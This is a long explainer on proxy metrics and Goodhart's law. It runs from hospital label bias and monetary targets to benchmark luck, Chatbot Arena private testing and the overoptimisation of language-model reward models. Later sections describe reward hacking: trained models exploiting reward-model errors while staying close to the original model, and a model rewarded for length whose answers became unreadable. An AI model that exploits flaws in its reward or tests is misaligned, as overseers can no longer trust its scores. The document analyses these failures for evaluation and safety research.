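# Proxy metrics, Goodhart's law and the limits of spot checks in evaluating AI systems

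## What is a proxy metric, and what does Goodhart's law say?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an outcome they care about, usually because the outcome itself is slow, expensive or impossible to measure. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and the share of crimes solved is a proxy for good policing. Developers and buyers of AI systems also rely on proxies, mostly test scores, user ratings and a reviewer's impression of a sample of outputs. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the outcome once people use it to try to control that outcome. A proxy can also be wrong before anyone uses it this way, and one of the best-documented cases is a piece of American hospital software.

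### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so commercial software helps choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one widely used program gave to patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the program's inputs, its training objective and the patients' medical records. The sample held 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and referred the others above the 55th to their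 own doctors for a decision.

The score predicted spending well but illness much less well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, and laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients received less care for the same level of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, they generated $1,801 less spending a year, so an accurate forecast of spending ranked them below White patients who were equally sick. To explain the gap in care, Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on obstacles such as transport and child care, on distrust of the health system, and on how doctors perceive Black patients.

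The researchers measured the effect by simulating a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Human review had corrected little of this disparity. The patients the hospital actually enrolled were 19.2% Black. In simulations that drew from the same bands of scores, the share was 18.3% when patients were picked at random within each band and 26.9% when those with the worst predicted health were picked.

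Changing what the model predicted did help. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, one on total spending, one on avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) and one on the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% with total spending to 26.7% with chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Retraining the software to predict a combined index of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Researchers now call this kind of error label bias, where the label is the quantity that a model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and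 everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) treats the hospital software as a well-known example.

The mismatch between score and illness arose without anyone gaming the ranking by running up medical bills. It appeared at ordinary scores as well as at the top.

### Terms and notation

The outcome that people care about is the goal, written G, and the quantity that they measure in its place is the proxy, written M. In the hospital, G was a patient's need for care and M was predicted spending. The comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made can then be put in one line. A score free of the bias they were looking for satisfies

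E[G | M, Black] = E[G | M, White],

which means that patients with equal scores have equal needs on average, whatever their race. With actual spending in the place of G the equation roughly held. With health in the place of G it failed.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the same letters in a simple model of decision-making. A regulator, their word for anyone who uses a metric to make decisions, faces a set of possible states. The regulator knows the proxy value M(s) of each state s but not its true value G(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states for which M(s) ≥ c. This setup describes a release decision if s is a candidate AI model, M(s) is its test score and c is the score that a company requires before release.

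Raising c increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a system or a choice is pushed towards higher values of the proxy. This pressure can come from selection of this kind, from training a system to raise M, or from paying people according to M. A Goodhart effect occurs when the relation between M and G weakens or collapses under such pressure.

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks and spot checks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing systems. In a spot check, someone examines a small sample of a system's outputs or actions and judges the whole from it. The sample may differ from the rest, and the examiner's verdict on each item is itself only a proxy for what people want. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its users take it to measure. The hospital's score was a highly valid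 measure of future spending but a much less valid measure of need. An auditor who compared predicted with actual bills in a few hundred files would have found little wrong with it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, but they could influence it only indirectly and after a delay. They began to set targets for a monetary aggregate, a total such as cash plus certain bank deposits, which seemed easier to manage. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart describes the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of his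 1975 paper).

By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the damage seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

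Later experience with monetary targets is consistent with Goodhart's remark but doesn't prove it. By the late 1970s the seven largest Western economies all had such targets, according to Argy, Brennan and Stevens (1989), and most of the countries that adopted them later changed the aggregate they targeted. Inflation still fell in most of those countries, though it is unclear how much the targets contributed. A proxy can stop tracking its goal even while the goal improves for other reasons.

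The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion by studying social programmes. Campbell's 1976 paper, reprinted in 2011, proposes two "pessimistic laws", which later writers merged into one. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, but some of it is persuasive. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell attributes this to jobs and power having long depended on votes, while hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions.

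Campbell's police example illustrates both laws. Some departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could leave complaints unrecorded until they had solved them, which corrupted the rate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which corrupted justice. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests were useful when teachers aimed at general competence, but highly corruptible when teachers aimed at the scores.

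The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about the spread of auditing in British universities. Strathern was restating Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and who had attached Goodhart's name to the idea. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more people expect every student to get one.

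Goodhart's claim is about a statistical relationship, and it leaves open why the relationship collapses. In his later account he connects it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy are a misleading guide to the new one. Goodhart thinks his version is broader, because the authorities may also change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, to claim success. Campbell's claim is about people under pressure, and it covers damage to the activity being measured, which Goodhart's does not. Strathern's version omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", so it presents a tendency as a rule without exceptions. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a measure may lose some accuracy when it becomes a target and still be a good measure. Her example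 does not require dishonesty, because the grade stops separating students even if nearly all of them earn an upper second by learning the material.

The hospital software was faulty from the beginning, so none of the three claims describes it. A proxy may never have tracked the goal, may track it imperfectly but steadily, or may track it until the proxy comes under pressure. Spending is the first kind when the task is to compare the needs of Black and White patients, even though spending and illness are highly correlated in the population as a whole. A player's height is the second kind, an imperfect but steady guide to ability at basketball. The monetary aggregates are the third kind, because they had a good record until central banks began using them to guide policy.

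One careful comparison of M with G, before anyone relies on M, can expose an error like the hospital's, but it cannot rule out a later collapse in the relationship between them. The central banks had in effect made that comparison, and they chose their aggregates because the historical relationship looked sound. Detecting a Goodhart effect requires measuring G again after the pressure has begun.

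### Four forms and the argument over them

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant developed the classification in 2018. MIRI's *New paper* illustrates each mechanism with an example from basketball.

- In the regressional form, choosing the highest scores also chooses measurement error that happened to be favourable, so a team that recruits on height alone will not get the best player.
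- In the extremal form, optimisation reaches a range of scores where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- In the causal form, the measurer's own intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal to match, as when someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the game.
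- In the adversarial form, an agent with aims of its own exploits the proxy or its use, as a hopeful professional does by lying about height.

The forms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their forms do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online essay, makes that point against the regressional form. Suppose that players' average skill rises with height across the whole range, and that none of the other three mechanisms is present. A team that selects for height will still miss the best player, but height was an imperfect guide before the selection and is no worse afterwards, so the relationship has not collapsed and the measure has not ceased to be good. The essay concedes, as a technicality, that the correlation between two quantities usually falls when one looks only at a narrow range of them. It suggests reserving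 Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error that anyone should expect from an imperfect correlation.

The essay's other objection is that the "adversarial" category is too broad. An incentive may reward the wrong final result. It may also reward the right final result but push people the wrong way before they reach it. For example, if a tax took 10% of all income from people below a threshold and 15% of all income from people above it, someone just over the threshold would keep more by earning slightly less. Executives who inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus seem to be a different case, since they corrupt the information itself. The adversarial category is also defined by agents and their aims, while the regressional and extremal categories are defined by statistics, so it is hard to show that the four categories are distinct or cover every case. The essay eventually accepts this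 mix of definitions as the best anyone can realistically do.

In a comment on the essay, David Manheim agreed that the adversarial form was less clear than the others and needed more work. He pointed to his later paper on failures involving several agents, where his main argument is that all such failures are underlying single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This explains why the adversarial category is so broad, since an adversary can produce any of the other three forms on purpose. The argument doesn't supply the finer divisions the essay asked for, but the 2018 paper had made a start by separating agents who exploit a metric for aims they already had from agents who respond to an incentive the regulator created.

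The essay is right about Goodhart's words on the regressional form, but the form still matters in practice. Without an estimate of how far a top score is likely to exceed the true result by chance, an observer may mistake an ordinary shortfall for gaming. The same mistake is possible with Goodhart's own evidence. Central banks picked the aggregates with the most stable past relationships, and that stability was partly luck, so the relationships would probably have weakened somewhat even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour.

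## Why does the top scorer disappoint even when nobody cheats?

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the winner of a ranking usually owes part of its score to luck. It usually scores lower when measured again because the luck does not repeat. This happens even when nobody games the test and its only flaw is ordinary noise.

### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose that a candidate's score is its goal value plus an independent error, M = G + ξ. Centre G on zero, so that it stands for how far a candidate lies above or below the average, and let G and ξ both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with errors that average zero. The best forecast of G from M is then a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of G, the covariance is simply var(G), while the variance of M is var(G) + var(ξ).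 Therefore

E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any error, so the forecast is closer to the average than the score is. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and we should expect a candidate who scores 10 points above average to be only 5 points better than average, with luck accounting for the other 5. The fraction also equals the square of the correlation between M and G, so even with a correlation of 0.9, only 81% of high scorers' lead over the average is real, on average.

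This gap can appear even when the test is unbiased, meaning that for a candidate of known quality the errors cancel out on average and E[M | G] = G. It appears only when someone infers quality from the score. Moderately good candidates far outnumber excellent ones, so a very high score comes more often from a good candidate with good luck than from an excellent candidate with bad luck. For the same reason, low scorers tend to improve on a second test.

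The formula shrinks every score by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change. The top scorer is still the best bet, but it offers a smaller improvement than its score suggests.

### Choosing the best of many

Selection among equally good candidates is the extreme case. G is the same for all of them, so every difference in M is error, and choosing the top scorer selects the largest error and does not improve G. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an expected 1.54 standard deviations of the error with 10 candidates, and by about 2.0 with 27.

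Real candidates usually differ in quality, so picking the top scorer does help. The right-hand column below shows the case where quality varies as much as the error does, so half of the winner's lead is real.

| Candidates | Luck in the winner's score if all are equally good | Winner's real advantage over the average if quality varies as much as error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
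| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

(All figures are in standard deviations of the error.)

The values in both columns grow slowly as candidates are added. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds less than one standard deviation of luck, because normally distributed errors become rare very quickly as they get larger.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

Auction theorists knew a version of this effect as the winner's curse. If many bidders each make an unbiased estimate of what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler extended the point to any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, and called it the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an online explainer, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are each worth exactly zero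 and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment is 0.85, the first figure in the table. It shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because estimation errors are then less likely to change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction replacing their original numbers for that case after finding an error in their simulation, but the corrected numbers show the same pattern.

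In their Bayesian remedy, the decision-maker starts with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are, and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. The shrinkage formula above is the simplest version. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the blogger co-wrote a paper that used much the same kind of analysis and was published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

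The correction matters most when some estimates are noisier than others, because the highest estimate may then no longer be the best choice. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia article, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a bad option about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate among the bad options is typically about $96, against about $12 among the good ones. If the decision-maker knows that options of this kind average −$5, with a standard deviation of $15, they can shrink each estimate toward that average. Shrinkage keeps only 2% of the $96 estimate's distance from the average, which brings it down to about −$3. It keeps 98% of the $12 estimate's distance,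 so that estimate stays at about $12 and the decision-maker picks the good option.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The optimizer's curse concerns errors in estimating the right quantity, which more data reduces. Yudkowsky's addition concerns errors in defining the quantity. Suppose people give an AI system a formal target that differs slightly from what they value. As the system learns more, it estimates the target more accurately, but the gap between the target and their values remains. A system that searches for the highest value of the target will tend to find places where that gap is large, even if it has no wish to exploit it. A training method that adjusts a model step by step to raise its score, rather than choosing from a list of candidates, also follows upward errors in that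 score. According to Arbital, the problem should grow with a system's power, since a wider search can find smaller flaws.

The argument does not show how bad the result will be. In a caveat included in the Arbital article, Scott Garrabrant notes that if the proxy and the goal follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, choosing the highest proxy value is the best available strategy and will probably yield a very good result. According to the article, nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for the curse, but later work on how the errors are distributed supplies some.

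### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers of AI systems routinely train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. The most thoroughly argued case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote and has since become LMArena and then Arena. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings R:

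P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%. The method accounts for opponents' strength, so not every pair of models has to be compared directly. It also assumes that each published rating is an unbiased estimate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private testing breaks this assumption. Some developers could enter several unreleased variants under false names, see the ratings and publish only the model they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for vision models, and none from academic laboratories. According to the conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then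 released one model publicly, and it ranked second. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recording the highest rating as the number of variants grew. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could pick from many variants while the stronger family's developer entered only one.

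The team also ran two tests on the live site. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance would often produce a 17-point gap. They then entered two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their margins of error overlap slightly, so the 38-point gap may be partly luck and partly a real difference.

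Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect. Their public reply put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the spread of the simulated variants was chosen arbitrarily and determined the result, and that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error in their ratings. The operators also see helping a developer find a variant that voters really do prefer as part of a benchmark's job.

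The operators' figure for the size of the luck is more plausible. If a model's opponents are evenly matched with it and have known ratings, the standard error of its rating after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or about 6 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants would then gain around 14 points from luck, and the best of 27 around 13. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require far fewer votes or real differences between the variants. But the operators' answer still leaves developers who test dozens of variants with an unfair advantage over those who enter one, and it helps readers only if the model with the high rating is the one they can use. That was not the case for Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which the operators said Meta should have made clear that its listed entry was a version customised to please human voters. They promised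 to add the publicly downloadable version to the ranking.

From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena marked the released model's rating as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to list retired models publicly and release all the votes behind the leaderboard. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rule covered any rating based on pre-release votes, however many variants the developer had tested. A developer who wanted a rating at launch also had to confirm in writing that the released model was identical to the tested one. Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck because they played no part in choosing the winner. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. A later version of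 Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple private variants, and the site still reports their results only to the developer.

### Luck on fixed benchmarks

Luck also affects benchmarks that use a fixed answer key instead of voters, because their tasks are only a sample of those the designers could have chosen, and a model may happen to suit that sample. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates the top scores on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models on that draw. They subtracted the winner's score on the full set from its score on the draw. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because each draw had fewer tasks than the full set.

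In a snapshot from February 2026, two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 percentage points was luck. That correction is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025. Of the 173 models, 13 were in a leading group that the tasks could not put in order. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test with only 50 tasks.

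Xu and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The leader's score fell by an average of 2.38 points. After the correction, the discrepancy was 0.73 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. It would also affect a private benchmark, since it does not depend on anyone having seen the questions.

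A simple best-of-N calculation would have predicted much more luck. At a score of 79%, 500 tasks give a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best of 173 equally good models with independent errors would gain nearly 5 points from luck. The actual figure is lower because most of the models are clearly worse than the leaders, and because models tend to fail on the same tasks. An error shared by all candidates doesn't change their ranking, so if every pair of errors has correlation r, the expected luck is multiplied by √(1 − r).

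Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, applied this reasoning to private variants on fixed benchmarks. In one family of closely related models, the correlation between overall scores was 0.46, which would cut the luck in the best of 27 from 2.0 standard deviations to about 1.5. Depending on the correlation assumed, they calculate that 27 related variants call for the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't observe the true correlation, so they calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each possible value. They also examined 394 claims that one model beat the next-ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. For 391 of these claims, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant, so ordinary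 noise undermined far more of them than hidden selection did.

Adding more tasks does not reduce every kind of error. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and a score from a single judge reflects that judge's biases however many answers it grades. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average result on one safety test, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In a separate analysis of Chatbot Arena data, Messing estimates that a design informed by such measurements reduces the scope for gaming a benchmark by roughly 43%.

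### Why the tail of the error matters

These calculations assume that errors are roughly normal, so very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand triggers a scoring fault that adds ten standard deviations to its score, and that the proxy is otherwise perfect. Someone who picks the highest scorer of 10 candidates will encounter the fault about 1% of the time and may conclude that the proxy works. Someone who picks the highest scorer of 10,000 will almost certainly choose one of the ten or so faulty cases, however good the other candidates are.

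A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and a light tail otherwise. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, in which doubling the size of an event divides its probability by a fixed factor, have heavy ones. When G and ξ both have light tails and their sum M is very large, both are usually fairly large. But if ξ has a much heavier tail than G, a very large M nearly always comes from an enormous error ξ and an ordinary G.

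*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens as someone keeps an ever smaller top fraction of candidates, ranked by M, assuming the error is independent of the goal.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the proxy among those selected fades very slowly |
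| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | The proxy becomes almost perfect among the top scorers |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the goal's | The correlation among the top scorers turns negative |

They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. A falling correlation does not by itself establish a problem, because the goal can still be improving, as the first row shows.

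The strong version follows from a property of power laws. When an error exceeds a large value x, the expected excess is proportional to x. Worse candidates need larger errors to pass a given threshold, so those that pass overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the error's density falls as the fourth power of its size and the threshold is 10. Among the candidates that pass, the worse ones, with G = 0, score 15 on average, while those with G = 1 average 14.5.

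El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed cases that, with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. The rule does not always hold. In their own example with power laws for both quantities, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million. Because a correlation describes the whole range of candidates, it is not enough to determine how strictly one can safely select.

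Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar division and applied it to the training of language models. They proved that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, E[G | M ≥ t] returns to the average E[G] as the threshold t rises, so in the limit selection does no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a normal tail is, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as t rises.

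Their main result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model scores a language model's outputs by predicting human judgements, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P and Q are an output's probabilities under the new and original models respectively. They hope that a model that stays close to the original cannot exploit the reward model's errors very much.

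Kwa and colleagues showed that this hope fails when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the new model copies the original, except that it produces outputs with a reward above t with probability 1/t. Its average reward rises by about 1, and its KL divergence from the original is about (1/t) × log((1/t)/q), where q is the original model's probability of producing such outputs. If q falls as 1/t³, the divergence is 0.014 at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000, so the model can gain the same reward while barely diverging from the original. With a normal tail, the divergence instead rises from about 5 at t = 10 to about 10 at t = 20. When the divergence is tiny, the model can hardly have become better or worse at meeting a light-tailed goal, so nearly all of the extra reward is error. The theorem shows that such models exist but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think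 the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and another 16,000 chatbot-written sequences with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and only the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Using the best discovery 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small models, and the search reached only a minute part of the possible texts. They also measure the tail of the reward rather than the error, although a light tail in one usually implies a light tail in the other.

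Independence is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they show that light tails may not help without it. In their example, G is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with G between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else has no error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these candidates, because only their scores contain error. As the threshold rises, the expected G of those who pass levels off at no more than about 1, whereas it would keep growing if the errors were independent of G.

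*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds even worse cases. In one, the error at any given level of the goal has only an exponential tail, but its typical size is larger where the goal is lower. Pushing the proxy up then drives the goal towards zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar link between error and goal explains earlier experiments in which strong optimisation against a reward model, such as by generating many answers and keeping the top scorer, eventually made the answers worse.

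## Why does a proxy fail at extreme scores after working at ordinary ones?

Measuring the top scorer again shows whether luck raised its score, but it does not detect the extremal form of Goodhart's law. In that form, optimisation has moved beyond the range where the proxy tracked the goal, so the proxy gives the same wrong score each time.

### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two mechanisms. In model insufficiency, the relation between the metric M and the goal G is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that fits only where they had data. For example, they may fit a straight line because the curve is too slight to notice in the observed range. In a change of regime, the relation itself changes at some boundary, so that G = M + x up to the boundary and G = M + y above it. For example, if an instrument reads too low once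 the wind exceeds its design limits, the usual relation between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds above those limits.

To see how model insufficiency does harm, suppose that the quality G of an answer depends on its length x, in hundreds of words, as G = 10x − x². A developer who doesn't know this rates answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words and fits the best straight line to the ratings, M = 5 + 5x.

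| Length in words | True quality G | Quality predicted by the line, M |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 |
| 200 | 16 | 15 |
| 300 | 21 | 20 |
| 400 | 24 | 25 |
| 500 | 25 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 55 |
| 1,200 | −24 | 65 |

The line is off by exactly one point at each of the four lengths the developer rated, and its correlation with quality across them is 0.98. A little noise in the ratings would hide the curve. But anyone who uses the line to choose a length will pick the longest answer allowed. Lengthening an answer from 400 words to 500 still improves quality slightly, but lengthening it to 1,200 makes it far worse than the shortest answer.

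Suppose the line is exactly right up to 400 words, but the software cuts off everything after that, including the conclusion. This cut-off is a change of regime, and no number of ratings of short answers would reveal it, although enough precise ones could have revealed the curve in the first example.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a similar failure. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Responses were cut off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the yes or no had to come last. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model's 35 or so readable answers were right 65.7% of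 the time, against 55.6% before training, so there is little sign that it became worse at law. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether it had also learned to avoid giving an answer.

### How developers train and use a reward model

The most detailed measurements of extremal failure come from reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score M, and training adjusts the scores to predict the recorded choices as well as possible. The Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses for its ratings, converts the scores into predictions.

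Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest M, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Either method moves the answers away from those the original model would typically have given. Researchers measure this shift by the KL divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over the new answers, where P is an answer's probability after optimisation and Q its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It is log 2, or 0.69 nats, if the new model never gives answers that made up half of the original's output and doubles the probability of all the others. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for n = 10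 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It doesn't measure whether the answers have become better or worse.

A reward model learns mostly from ordinary answers, but optimisation favours answers that were rare in its training data. According to Wang and colleagues, superficial features that correlate with quality then dominate the score. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep adding points for length, however long the answer gets.

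### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a synthetic "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose score stood in for G. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

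As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a gold score of zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n sampling: G = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: G = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets the initial gain and b sets the strength of the later decline.

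Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at distance d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (A chart caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b·e^(a/b − 1).

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score in best-of-n sampling is G = d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2.

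| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

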